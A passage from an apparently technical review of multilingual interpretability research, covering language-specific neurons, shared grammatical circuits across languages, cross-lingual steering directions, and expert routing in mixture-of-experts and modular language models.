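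Gains from activating another language's neurons are not clear evidence of transfer. Activating one Germanic language's neurons tended to help other Germanic languages, but related languages had many of the same neurons. Swedish and Danish shared more than two thirds of theirs, so most of the neurons activated for Swedish were also Danish neurons. Hindi and Urdu improved with almost any language's neurons, which suggests that the intervention has a general effect. In translation, some of the gain could come simply from the model producing the right language more often.

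Rahmanisa and colleagues replaced activations and found that amplifying another language's neurons lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 7.2 points on the two commonsense tests. Mondal and colleagues' main conclusion is therefore fairly well supported. These neurons can influence which language a model writes in, but there is little evidence that they transfer skills from one language to another.

### The same score applied to programming languages

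Programming languages are also different ways to do the same task, because the same algorithm can be written in Python, Java or Rust. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the entropy score to English and 11 programming languages. They selected the same number of neurons for each language, initially about 400, because the usual procedure selects many more for some languages than for others.

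In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a language's neurons usually raised perplexity most in that language. The method worked poorly for C# and Java, whose neurons affected other languages almost as much. The model's internal states for these two languages also aligned best with those for the other languages when it processed equivalent programs. Closely related programming languages thus appear to share neurons, much like French and Spanish. But Java and C# also look alike and have many of the same keywords, so the overlap could reflect spelling and punctuation as much as shared representations of programs.

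CodeLlama 7B, which is Llama 2 with extensive further training on code, had hardly any effective neurons specific to one programming language. When Kargaran and colleagues switched off more than 12,500 neurons, performance sometimes fell more on other languages than on the targeted one. They suggest that the extra training on code led the model to share neurons across programming languages. This would fit the argument that training on many variants of a task favours a single procedure, but the two models also differ in their general training data and vocabulary.

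English was the only language with clearly separate neurons in CodeLlama, but it has very few when compared with other human languages. The difference is most likely due to which languages English is compared with. A neuron that fires on English, French and German prose looks shared when English is compared with French and German, but specific to English when it is compared with Python and Rust.

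The set of languages compared also affects where the neurons appear to be. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found few language-specific neurons in the first 16 layers and most of them in layers 17 to 28. Older models had early and late peaks, and they suggest the contrast may come from differences in architecture or training data. For programming languages in the same model, the largest group was in the first five layers, and a smaller one was around layers 18 to 22. Neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the last three layers.

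### Room for a shared middle

If a network's languages share its middle layers, language-specific neurons should be concentrated near the first and last layers, and Llama 2 70B fits this pattern well. In Llama 3.1, language-specific neurons become common from just after the halfway point, so its shared region may end earlier.

A low count doesn't prove that the middle layers are fully shared. The 1% cut-off excludes neurons that fire twice as often on Chinese as on other languages, and a layer could contain many of those. A neuron can also fire equally often in two languages but have a different function in each, as with the recurring translation features in Gemma. Srivastav's results show that middle layers also carry a language signal, since adding a direction there changed the output even though removing it did not.

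None of this requires separate modules, because a network can carry a language marker alongside a shared computation, as the transcoder results suggested. Such a network might give the Everest answer if it lost part of the machinery for Chinese output. A shared middle is harder to reconcile with tasks that require different computations in different languages, such as making a verb agree with its subject, which only some languages require.

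## Circuits for grammar across languages

Languages share some grammatical operations but not others. In both English and Chinese, a reader has to work out which of two people received a drink, but only English requires a special verb form for the past. If a multilingual model reuses a circuit wherever two languages need the same operation, it should use the same attention heads in English and Chinese to identify the recipient, and partly different components to choose the verb form. If it has a separate module for each language, it should use different components for both tasks.

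### Finding the name that was not repeated

The sentence "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" comes from a standard test, indirect object identification. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other one. Zhang and colleagues list five types of attention head that do the work:

- Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "Susan" to the first and mark the name as repeated.
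- Previous-token heads and induction heads detect the repetition by a longer route. A previous-token head records at each position which token came before it, and an induction head uses that record to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, Susan) reduce the name movers' attention to both occurrences of "Susan".
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.

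Researchers find such circuits with path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. In ordinary patching, replacing a head's output can affect every later component, so researchers can't tell which route produced a large effect. Path patching sends the replacement along only one route, for instance from a given head straight to the final logits, and keeps the other heads at their original values. Researchers first look for heads that directly affect the logit of "Mary", then for earlier heads that affect those, working back towards the input. They must also choose a contrasting prompt, and the circuit they find depends heavily on that choice.

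BLOOM-560M gave a higher probability to the correct name than to the repeated one in 100% of English prompts and 95% of Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues used path patching and found almost the same attention heads in the same roles in both languages. This is consistent with the high correlation between how often each head contributed in English and in Chinese.

One might infer that training on both languages pushed BLOOM towards a common circuit. But GPT-2 small and the separately trained Chinese model, CPM, reached the same three steps with only one language each, so the similarity of the algorithms is no evidence of a pressure to share. (CPM ranked the right name first for only 57.5% of prompts, compared with 97.5% for GPT-2, so some of the remaining differences between the two circuits may come from skill and not from language.)

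The monolingual models had their heads in different places, so separate training doesn't explain why BLOOM uses the same heads for both languages. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the roles of the duplicate-token and induction heads on sequences of random tokens. A head that matches identical tokens works on any vocabulary, so once BLOOM had such heads for one language, it could probably use them for another without learning anything new, which may explain the sharing. Because indirect object identification relies on these heads, it is an especially favourable case for sharing.

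### Language-specific signals in shared heads

Two languages can use the same head but supply it with different information. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a way to trace what makes a head attend where it does. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from position d to position s is

score = x_d · Ω · x_s = sum over k of σ_k · (x_d · u_k) · (v_k · x_s).

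Here x_d and x_s are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, and Ω is a matrix derived from the head's weights. Singular value decomposition breaks Ω into pairs of directions u_k and v_k with strengths σ_k. Each pair works like a separate channel that raises the score when x_d contains u_k and x_s contains v_k.

Since the residual stream is a sum of outputs from earlier components, Franco and colleagues can calculate how much each component contributes through each channel. They remove the most influential contributions one by one until the head's attention to position s falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention. Repeating this for the earlier heads gives a circuit for a single prompt. The distance between two circuits is

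distance = 1 − connections in both circuits ÷ connections in at least one,

where two connections count as the same only if they link the same components through the same channel.

Franco and colleagues applied the method to mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, using indirect-object prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The languages shared heads, but some signals were language-specific. Circuits grouped first by whether the answer was the first or second name, and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing the most. The average distance between two languages' circuits correlated at 0.83 with their syntactic distance and at 0.88 with how distantly the languages are related. The figures were similar for Gemma 2 2B.

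Four languages make only six pairs, three of which match English with a Romance language, so the correlations may reflect little more than the difference between English and the Romance languages. Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. Different signals also don't imply separate modules. In GPT-2 small, one name-mover head received very different signals depending on the order of the names, although every prompt was in English. In mGPT, too, name order separated the circuits more than language did, so the language-specific variation is smaller than one that occurs within a single language.

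### A verb form that only English needs

To study the past tense, Zhang and colleagues used prompts such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", where the next word should be "walked". In the Chinese versions, the verb stays the same. They found two groups of important heads near the end of Qwen2-0.5B, which has 24 layers. Copy heads in layer 21 promoted the verb from the first sentence, along with its other forms and related words. Two heads in layer 19 promoted past-tense words in general. One of the two was often active on English prompts but not on Chinese ones.

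Zhang and colleagues then switched off each group and, in a separate test, the feed-forward blocks in the last few layers. A verb's rank is its position in the model's list of likely next tokens.

| Components switched off | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past-tense heads | Present-tense verbs rise 83 places, correct past forms hardly move | Correct verb rises 5 places |
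| Copy heads | Past-tense verbs fall 142 places, present-tense verbs 221 | Verbs fall 202 places |
| Late feed-forward blocks | Correct form ranks first for 18% of prompts, down from 58% | Correct verb ranks first for 24%, down from about 25% |

Without the late feed-forward blocks, Qwen ranked the past form above the present form for only 47% of English prompts, down from 97% and close to the 50% expected from guessing. The copy heads are essential in both languages, while the past-tense heads and late feed-forward blocks matter mainly in English. Qwen seems to use a shared circuit with additional components for English, rather than a separate circuit for each language or an identical procedure for both.

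The English parts may be less specific to English than they appear. Zhang and colleagues could run path patching only on English because the Chinese verb has no contrasting form, so their search could not have found heads that matter only in Chinese. Chinese can also mark a completed action with the particle "了" after the verb. The Chinese prompts left it out, but the supposedly English heads also promoted Chinese tokens that contain it. These heads may help express completed actions in either language but not have been needed for these Chinese prompts.

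### Verb agreement in 29 languages

English and Chinese differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show whether circuits depend on the grammatical operation or the language. Gidi and colleagues compared languages whose verbs change with the pronoun, such as Spanish, Hindi, Finnish and Turkish, with Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, whose verbs don't. English is in between.

They patched the output of one attention head at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run, which had a different pronoun, and measured the effect in two ways. Minimal-pair recovery is the fraction used earlier to explain activation patching, which measures how far a patch restores the gap between the logits of the right and the competing verb form. It doesn't work for Swedish, where "I" and "he" both take "talar" (speak) and the gap is always zero. For comparisons that include such languages,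 Gidi and colleagues used a broader measure:

target-logit recovery = logit of the right form after patching − its logit in the corrupted run.

Suppose patching a head raises the correct form's logit from 10 to 11 and lowers the competing form's from 12 to 11. Target-logit recovery is then 1. The gap between the two logits goes from −2 to 0, so if the clean gap is +2, minimal-pair recovery is 0.5. In Swedish, changing the pronoun can still make "talar" slightly more or less likely, and target-logit recovery measures how much of that change a head restores.

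The results for each language form a map with one value per head. Gidi and colleagues ignored the signs of these values and calculated the correlation between two languages' maps, within the same model and for the same change of pronoun. With minimal-pair recovery, the average correlation between inflecting languages was 0.59. It ranged from 0.50 for one of the contrasts between "we" and "they" to 0.69 for one between "I" and "you". The correlation wasn't limited to closely related languages. But they didn't include an unrelated task for comparison, and heads that matter for almost any prompt would raise the correlation for every pair of languages.

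With target-logit recovery, the maps of two inflecting languages were clearly more similar than those of an inflecting and a non-inflecting language. The English map was more similar to those of the inflecting languages for contrasts that involve a form such as "she speaks" than for contrasts where the English verb stays the same. This happened in all six models.

The language was English in both cases, so the result is good evidence that the similarity depends on the operation and not just on the language. It is weaker evidence on whether languages have separate circuits. When the verb doesn't change, patching has little to restore, so the map may consist mostly of small accidental effects. Two such maps would have little in common even if the model used the same circuits for both languages, and maps for pairs of non-inflecting languages were indeed not very similar. A low correlation between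 Spanish and Swedish may therefore mean that Swedish prompts don't engage the agreement circuit, rather than that Swedish has a separate one.

Gidi and colleagues also measured where the 20 most influential heads attended. The heads gave about 29% of their attention to the pronoun in inflecting languages, compared with 18% in non-inflecting ones. When two inflecting languages shared an influential head, it divided its attention among the pronoun, the infinitive and the rest of the prompt very similarly in both, with an average similarity of 0.93. A high similarity is expected, because most of the attention went to the rest of the prompt in every language. Even the average profiles of inflecting and non-inflecting languages would have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

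Keeping only successful prompts is a more serious limitation. Each language needed at least 50 usable prompts in a given model, and five of the original 34 languages, including Irish and Welsh, didn't reach that in any model. If a model handles some languages with a different and less reliable method, those languages are the most likely to drop out, so the filter favours finding common circuits. The requirement that verb forms differ only in their last token has a similar effect. It keeps the regular Spanish pair "meto" and "metes" (from "to put") but excludes "conozco" and "conoces" (from "to know"), where the stem also changes.

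The prompts are also closer to entries in a grammar book than to ordinary sentences, so some heads may help continue conjugation tables but matter less for agreement elsewhere. Gidi and colleagues patched only attention heads. This method would have missed much of the English-only computation in Qwen's past-tense circuit, which happened in feed-forward blocks.

### Directions learned in one language and tested in another

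A signal that works in several languages would be better evidence than similar maps. One example is the number direction that Ferrando and Costa-jussà moved from English to Spanish. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tested for such signals across 15 languages using distributed alignment search.

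The method learns a direction a, of length 1, that controls one grammatical property. Let b be the model's state at some point in "The man near the cabinet", and s its state at the same point in "The men near the cabinet". The intervention is

new state = b + (s·a − b·a)·a.

The intervention replaces the component of state b along direction a with that of state s, and leaves the rest of b unchanged. If b is (2, 5), s is (−3, 1) and a is (1, 0), the new state is (−3, 5). Training adjusts a until this replacement makes the model predict "are" instead of "is", while the model's weights stay fixed. Boguraev and colleagues learned a separate direction for each layer and each part of the sentence, in 100 steps of four examples each, and then applied these directions to sentences in other languages.

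| Construction | English example | Next token | Languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number agreement | The man / men near the cabinet | is / are | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | James / Mary lied because | he / she | 13 |
| Object extraction | I know that / what she saw | the / full stop | 7 |

In the last construction, "what" stands for the thing seen, so the sentence can end after "saw", whereas after "that" the verb needs an object. The four models were mGPT, Tiny Aya Base with 3.4 billion parameters, and the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. Boguraev and colleagues scored a direction by comparing the rise in probability of the new answer with the fall in probability of the old one, and took the best result over all layers.

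A trained direction could change the output without having much to do with grammar, so the study included two controls. One kept the sentences but replaced the answers with unrelated words such as "dog" and "run". The second applied each direction to the other two constructions. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than both controls in all four models. The number directions also still worked across languages when "has" and "have" replaced "is" and "are". Similar substitutions for object extraction gave weaker results, mostly not significantly better than those for unrelated words.

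Transfer was weaker between languages with less similar grammars. Boguraev and colleagues fitted a regression that allowed for differences between models and between individual languages. Each standard deviation of typological distance lowered the score by 0.43 to 0.58 for number agreement, 0.32 to 0.50 for pronoun gender, and 0.54 to 1.04 for object extraction, depending on the position in the sentence, and all of these effects were highly significant. Language family had a less consistent effect. Languages in the same family transferred better than others at only some positions for number agreement and pronoun gender, and no better for object extraction.

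Boguraev and colleagues expected more transfer in smaller models because they thought limited capacity encourages sharing, but model size had no significant main effect. For both kinds of agreement, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction, with more transfer in larger models. But they tested only four models, with between 1 and 3.4 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence against the capacity explanation. At three of the six positions in the agreement sentences, typological distance mattered slightly more in larger models.

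The effect of distance may not be purely grammatical. Languages with similar grammars also tend to share more tokens and related words, and Boguraev and colleagues did not have enough data to separate these factors. Transfer between languages with different scripts still exceeded the controls, so shared tokens can't be the whole explanation.

The sentences in different languages had matching vocabulary, so the directions might have captured links between translated words instead of an abstract property such as plural. Boguraev and colleagues argue that such links would not weaken as grammars diverge, but that isn't obvious, since a model may also align words better between related languages. The test with "has" and "have" is more convincing, although it changed only the verb and kept the same nouns. For pronoun gender, the transferred signal may not be grammatical, because the choice of "he"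 or "she" after a name depends on whether the person is a man or a woman, and models can represent such concepts independently of language.

Even when a direction transfers between languages, the rest of the mechanism may differ. Boguraev and colleagues give the example of Arabic, which has singular, plural and a dual form for exactly two things. An English number direction might work less well in Arabic, but the method wouldn't show how the model handles the dual.

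### Errors carried over from another language

If languages share components, what a model learns from one language should sometimes cause mistakes in another. Linguists who study bilingual people call the effect of one language's grammar on another crosslinguistic influence. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in small GPT-2 models that each learned English and one of 15 first languages.

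Training lasted 64,000 steps. English was introduced at step 0, 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000, and the training data included both languages from then on. Issam and colleagues tried to remove sentences that mix languages, about 48 million of them in Indonesian alone, so that the models could not learn from English words inside non-English text. For each bilingual model, they also trained an English-only model with the same tokenizer.

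The test was BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher average log-probability per token. Issam and colleagues separated helpful from harmful influence:

positive transfer = pairs that only the bilingual model gets right ÷ all pairs,

negative transfer = pairs that only the English-only model gets right ÷ all pairs.

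If both models get 77 of 100 pairs right but disagree on 10, their accuracy is the same while both transfer rates are 5%.

When English was introduced late in training, negative transfer was greater if the first language was syntactically further from English. The strength of the rank correlation was 0.74 when English was introduced at step 48,000, but 0.37 and not significant when both languages were present from the start. Late-English models make more mistakes partly because they have seen less English, but this doesn't explain why distant first languages did more harm, since all 15 of these models had the same number of training steps with English.

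The study is reasonable but indirect evidence that reuse can cause errors. A model trained first on Japanese might make mistakes in English because it applies Japanese word order, or because its weights are a poor starting point for learning English. Only the first would be an error from reusing Japanese grammar. Researchers could tell them apart by checking whether the mistakes match the grammar of the first language, but the main results don't show this because they average over 67 kinds of grammatical contrast.

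Issam and colleagues tried to bring out the first language's influence with priming, an established method in research on bilingual people. They put a translation of the grammatical sentence before each English pair. This mainly increased positive transfer in the later layers for German, French and Spanish, but increased negative transfer for Japanese, Korean and Thai.

The priming effect seems to depend on more than sentence structure. A prime with the same grammatical construction but different words had about the same effect as an unrelated sentence. Compared with a direct translation, both gave less positive and more negative transfer. Translations with scrambled word order increased negative transfer by about twice as much as those primes did. The prime's meaning and vocabulary evidently matter, so the priming results are weaker evidence for shared grammar than the comparison of first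 languages.

Issam and colleagues identified neurons that responded more strongly to grammatical English sentences than to ungrammatical ones. Switching these off lowered accuracy by up to 3%, compared with less than 1% for random neurons. Models with more similar first languages shared more of these neurons, but only when English came after the first language. The partial correlation between this overlap and syntactic distance was never stronger than −0.37. The first language therefore seems to have only a modest influence on which neurons a model uses for English grammar.

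### Operation, family or data

Language family is the weakest predictor of which languages share circuits. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are Germanic languages like German and Icelandic, but their verbs don't change with the subject in the prompts that Gidi and colleagues used. The languages whose verbs do change formed a clear group, even though they include Turkish, Finnish and Hindi, which belong to three different families. When Boguraev and colleagues grouped languages by how their directions transferred, the groups matched language families only loosely.

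The amount of training data predicts transfer between languages somewhat better than grammatical similarity does, at least in one case. Boguraev and colleagues gave each language in mGPT a hub score, which is high if directions learned in that language work well in other languages and directions learned in other languages work well in it. They compared this score with the number of training documents in the language and with its average grammatical similarity to the other languages.

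| Correlation of hub score with | Number agreement | Pronoun gender | Object extraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of training documents | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Average similarity of grammar | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Grammatical similarity is a better predictor than the amount of data for every construction, though the two are close for pronoun gender. With only 7 to 13 languages per construction, these correlations are rough. The order in which a model sees the data also matters, and a document count doesn't capture it. Issam and colleagues found that bilingual models trained on a first language before English showed more transfer, both positive and negative, than models trained on the same amounts of text in both languages at once.

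The results best fit the idea that languages share a circuit when they need the same operation. English and Chinese use the same heads to find the name that appears once, Qwen has additional components for English verb forms, and English resembles inflecting languages more when its own verb has to change. How well the shared signals carry over probably depends more on how similar the languages are, since transfer falls with typological distance even among languages that all have number agreement. It is still unclear whether that similarity has to be grammatical, because grammar, vocabulary and spelling vary together. None of these models has more than about 9 billion parameters, so larger ones could behave differently.

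An artificial language could separate these factors. Researchers could train one model on ordinary English and a copy in which verbs never change with their subjects, using the same tokens and the same amount of text for both. They could train a second model on English and a copy that keeps agreement but uses different tokens. If sharing depends on a common operation, the second model should use the same agreement circuit for both languages despite the different tokens. The earlier experiments with copies of English give some reason to doubt this, because models that predict the next token often learned the two copies separately even though every grammatical operation was the same.

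## Models built with separate modules

Most of the models discussed so far are dense, so any separation between languages had to develop inside blocks that process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Some experts could therefore process only Korean or only Swahili.

### How a router chooses experts

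Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, summarize the calculation for a token with the state h:

g = W·h, α = softmax(TopK(g)), output = sum over the chosen experts of α_i·f_i(h).

- W is the router's matrix, with one row per expert, so g contains one score per expert.
- TopK keeps the K highest scores, and the softmax turns them into weights α_i.
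- f_i(h) is the output of expert i.

OLMoE, a small open model, has 64 experts in each layer and uses eight of them per token. Because only those eight run, developers can add experts, and therefore capacity, with little extra computation per token.

Suppose the router's row for expert 7 points along a direction that marks Korean text. Korean tokens then get a high score for expert 7, and English tokens usually go to other experts. The only experts that receive a gradient from a token are the ones chosen for it, so Korean and English rarely conflict in expert 7's weights. If this split lowers the training loss, gradient descent can strengthen it by adjusting the router. If both languages do better with a shared expert, which learns from more text, training can route them to the same one instead. Neither outcome requires language labels, and in both cases all languages share the attention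 heads.

Developers usually add a second penalty, the load-balancing loss, which rises when some experts receive far more tokens than others. The final assignment of tokens to experts is therefore a compromise between predicting text well and spreading tokens evenly.

### Routing at different depths

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared routing between languages in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE and GPT-OSS-20B, all of which learned mostly from English. They ran English sentences and their translations into 12 languages through each model. For each sentence and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over all tokens, which gave a distribution q over the experts. They then compared the distributions for a sentence and its translation, q and r, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

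D(q, r) = ½·KL(q‖m) + ½·KL(r‖m), where m = (q + r)/2.

With base-2 logarithms, D is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for two languages with no expert in common. If English divides its tokens equally between experts 1 and 2, and Korean between experts 2 and 3, D is 0.5. Bandarkar and colleagues also corrected for routers concentrating on fewer experts in later layers, which would otherwise distort comparisons between layers.

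Divergence from English was high in the first and last layers and low in between, the same U-shape seen in dense models. The U-shape was clearest in Qwen3. In OLMoE, which handles few languages well, most languages didn't show it, although French and Chinese did. Phi's first layer routed all languages to the same few experts, and Bandarkar and colleagues couldn't explain why.

The models scored higher on the reading test Belebele in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. The correlation between routing divergence from English and accuracy ranged from −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers, and from −0.40 to −0.60 in GPT-OSS. Routing for Bambara, on which the models did little better than guessing, diverged from English throughout. The routing didn't necessarily cause the errors, since a model that barely understands Bambara probably produces confused states,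 which could lead to both unusual routing and wrong answers.

### Language experts and task experts

To find specialized experts, Bandarkar and colleagues measured how much more often each expert was active on a particular kind of text than on general English text:

Δ = share of tokens using the expert in the special text − share using it in general English.

An expert counted as multilingual if Δ exceeded a threshold for any other language, and as a task expert if Δ exceeded it for English mathematics or medical text. At thresholds of 0.3 or more, no expert in any of the four models was both. Few experts exceed such high thresholds, so some of this separation could be due to chance. Routing for mathematics and medicine differed most from routing for general text in the middle layers, the opposite of the pattern for languages, though this difference was weaker.

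Next, they steered the router while a model answered questions in languages other than English. They raised the scores of the middle-layer experts that the model used for the same subject in English. In most cases they added half a standard deviation of the token's router scores, and in the others they forced the model to use those experts. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the non-English languages.

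| Model | Mathematics experts promoted | Mathematics accuracy | Medical experts promoted | Medical accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 76.4 → 78.0 | 23 | 68.2 → 69.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 57.5 → 58.9 | 2 | 57.8 → 58.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9 | 68.9 → 71.5 | 6 | 63.8 → 64.5 |

In English, mathematics scores fell slightly in all three models, so the gains don't come from using more mathematics experts in general. They fit the explanation that the models could use these experts in the other languages but didn't always do so. Steering even slightly outside the middle layers lowered accuracy, as did promoting multilingual experts there.

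The gains are small, and Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the threshold and strength for each model, which can make them look more reliable than they are. Results also varied by language. On a test with 250 questions per language, the Swahili score rose 9.6 points in GPT-OSS, while the Thai score fell 4.4 points in Qwen3.

### Follow-up studies from 2026

*RA-MoE* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether languages use the same experts for arithmetic. For each language (English, Chinese and Spanish), the researchers selected the eight of 64 experts in each middle layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite most associated with solving grade-school mathematics problems. Overlap between two languages is again the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

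| Sets of experts | Overlap |
| --- | --- |
| Arithmetic in two different languages | 0.458 |
| Arithmetic and general knowledge questions, both in English | 0.054 |
| Random sets | 0.071 |

An overlap of 0.458 means that two languages had about five of their eight arithmetic experts in common, compared with about one for random sets. The shared arithmetic experts received 18.4% of the routing weight in English, 18.3% in Chinese and 17.5% in Spanish, and the distribution of this weight among those experts was nearly the same in all three languages. More than 80% of the weight went to other experts. Deng and colleagues compared routing weights only on problems that the model solved in all three languages, so the similarity may not extend to problems it failed to solve.

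Deng and colleagues got smaller gains when they applied steering to DeepSeek-V2-Lite, OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. On three tasks in six languages, average accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Most of the models and tasks differed from the earlier ones, so this isn't an exact replication, but it suggests that the earlier gains depend on the setting.

Adjusting the routing during further training was more effective. Deng and colleagues trained each model on a task in the target language. For problems the model had solved in English but not in that language, they added a penalty when its use of the task experts differed from the English pattern. Average accuracy was 2.4 points higher than with ordinary training. Chinese and Spanish also worked as reference languages. On Japanese problems, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy was 50.0% with ordinary training, 53.1% with English as the reference, 51.7%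 with Chinese and 51.2% with Spanish. In a test on Qwen1.5-MoE, applying the penalty in all layers instead of only the middle ones removed most of the benefit.

Chen and colleagues blocked experts exclusive to one language, meaning those that were among the most used for that language and were used mainly for it. Exclusive experts were again most common in the early and late layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table shows the model's accuracy, in percent, on mathematics problems in each language when they blocked that language's exclusive experts.

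| Layers with blocked experts | Swahili | Bengali | Average of six other languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.8 | 84.8 | 89.4 |
| Early | 6.8 | 53.6 | 87.4 |
| Middle | 48.0 | 84.0 | 89.5 |
| Late | 20.4 | 72.4 | 89.1 |

Across all eight languages, blocking the exclusive experts lowered accuracy by 11.4 points in early layers, 0.9 in middle layers and 6.1 in late layers, but nearly all of the loss was in Swahili and Bengali. Accuracy on this task barely changed for the other six languages, which included German, Japanese and English. The small effect in the middle layers is partly to be expected, because those layers had fewer exclusive experts to block.

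Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, found only half of the U-shape. They trained OLMoE on another 35 billion tokens, split equally among English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian, and expected its routing to become more language-specific. Instead, the model spread most languages' tokens over more experts, and clear differences between languages developed mainly in the final layers. Routing differed least in the first layer. One reason may be that OLMoE hadn't shown the U-shape for most languages before this training. Khandelwal and colleagues also compared averages over different documents in each language, not translations, and didn't correct for how concentrated the routing was.

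### Shared experts and shared computation

Two languages that use the same expert may still activate different neurons inside it, just as they can in a dense model's feed-forward blocks. So overlap in routing is weaker evidence of shared circuitry than overlap in individual neurons or features. The translation experiments in Gemma showed that even the same feature can have opposite effects in different languages.

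Averaging over a sentence hides further differences. If a model routes English nouns to expert 1 and English verbs to expert 2, and does the reverse for Korean, the two languages can have identical averages even though each expert does different work in each language. The steering results are better evidence of a common function, because steering with experts identified in English improved answers in other languages. Patching one expert's output from an English run into a Korean run would be a stronger test.

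Different routing doesn't prove different computation either. The load-balancing loss pushes the model to spread its tokens across experts, so several experts may learn much the same thing. The loss also penalizes reserving an expert for a rare language. If Swahili supplies 0.1% of the tokens, an expert that handles only Swahili is almost idle, while English has to be spread over many experts to balance the load. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that this is why tokens within a non-English sentence go to the same experts more often than tokens within an English one. The number of experts a language has to itself may reflect its share of the training text more than how different it is from other languages.

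Routers may also respond to spelling. In the final layer of Khandelwal and colleagues' model, routing similarity followed vocabulary overlap more closely than grammar or language family. Hindi and Marathi, which share about 90% of their tokens, had very similar routing, while English and Dutch, which share about 9%, did not. But vocabulary overlap explains only part of the pattern, since its rank correlation with routing divergence was −0.56.

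Counts of shared experts also vary widely between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares Hebrew with English in two base models, each with 128 experts per layer, and reports 94 shared experts in a Nemotron model but only 56 in the other. The paper calculates these counts by averaging the routing weights of equally numbered experts over all layers, which is questionable because the numbering is arbitrary in each layer.

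### A module for each language

Before these routing studies, researchers had built separation between languages into the architecture. Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) introduced X-MOD, a model trained to fill in hidden words, in *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*. All its languages share the attention heads and the main feed-forward blocks, but each language also has its own small feed-forward module in every layer, selected by the text's language label. The shared part has 270 million parameters, and each language's modules add 7 million.

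The baseline was the same network with a single set of modules shared by all languages, so both models needed the same computation per token. But with 60 languages, X-MOD stores about 690 million parameters, 2.5 times as many as the baseline.

Pfeiffer and colleagues trained X-MOD and the baseline on 13 to 75 languages. As they added languages, the baseline got worse even when the amount of text per language stayed constant, while X-MOD held steady or improved. With 13 languages and a short training run, however, the baseline was slightly better. Doubling the training put X-MOD ahead in English and almost closed the gap in other languages. Separate modules apparently took longer to become compatible with the shared part.

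X-MOD also provides a test of how well language and task separate. Pfeiffer and colleagues trained the shared weights on a task in English with the English modules frozen, then replaced those modules with Swahili ones. The model's accuracy in Swahili on the inference benchmark XNLI was 66.9%, compared with 62.1% for the baseline. The task training in English therefore remained useful with another language's modules.

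A language could also be added later by training only its modules and token vectors, and the results on XNLI were about as good as if the language had been there from the start. But adding modules for each language to an ordinary shared model after it was trained didn't make up for the curse of multilinguality. This suggests that interference had already affected the shared weights, although the added modules were trained for only 25,000 steps.

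### Separate models for groups of languages

*Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues, 2024) introduces X-ELM, which goes further and makes each expert a complete language model. Blevins and colleagues trained several copies of the 1.7-billion-parameter XGLM, each on a different group of languages. For comparison, they continued training a single copy on all 16 languages. Both setups used the same total number of training tokens, but eight experts need eight times as much storage as one model.

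The table compares the two designs with their baselines. The X-ELM figures are for eight experts, each covering two typologically similar languages. The X-ELM task scores come from prompts without worked examples.

| Design and test | Fully shared model | Separate modules or models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X-MOD, 60 languages: XNLI accuracy | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| X-MOD, 60 languages: finding names, F1 score | 58.8 | 62.8 |
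| X-MOD, 60 languages: answering questions (MLQA), F1 score | 64.2 | 66.7 |
| X-ELM, 10.5 billion tokens: perplexity (lower is better) | 12.97 | 12.19 |
| X-ELM, 21 billion tokens: perplexity (lower is better) | 12.68 | 11.77 |
| X-ELM, 21 billion tokens: XNLI accuracy | 44.3 | 44.2 |
| X-ELM, 21 billion tokens: choosing a story ending, accuracy | 56.1 | 57.8 |

Blevins and colleagues report an average perplexity improvement of 1.20 over the dense model, but that figure compares experts trained on 21 billion tokens with a dense model trained on 10.5 billion. When both are trained on the same number of tokens, the improvement is 0.78 or 0.91, depending on the budget. With 10.5 billion tokens, perplexity improved for every language, though the size of the improvement varied from language to language; it was only 0.10 for English and 3.03 for Hindi. These improvements had little effect on task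 performance.

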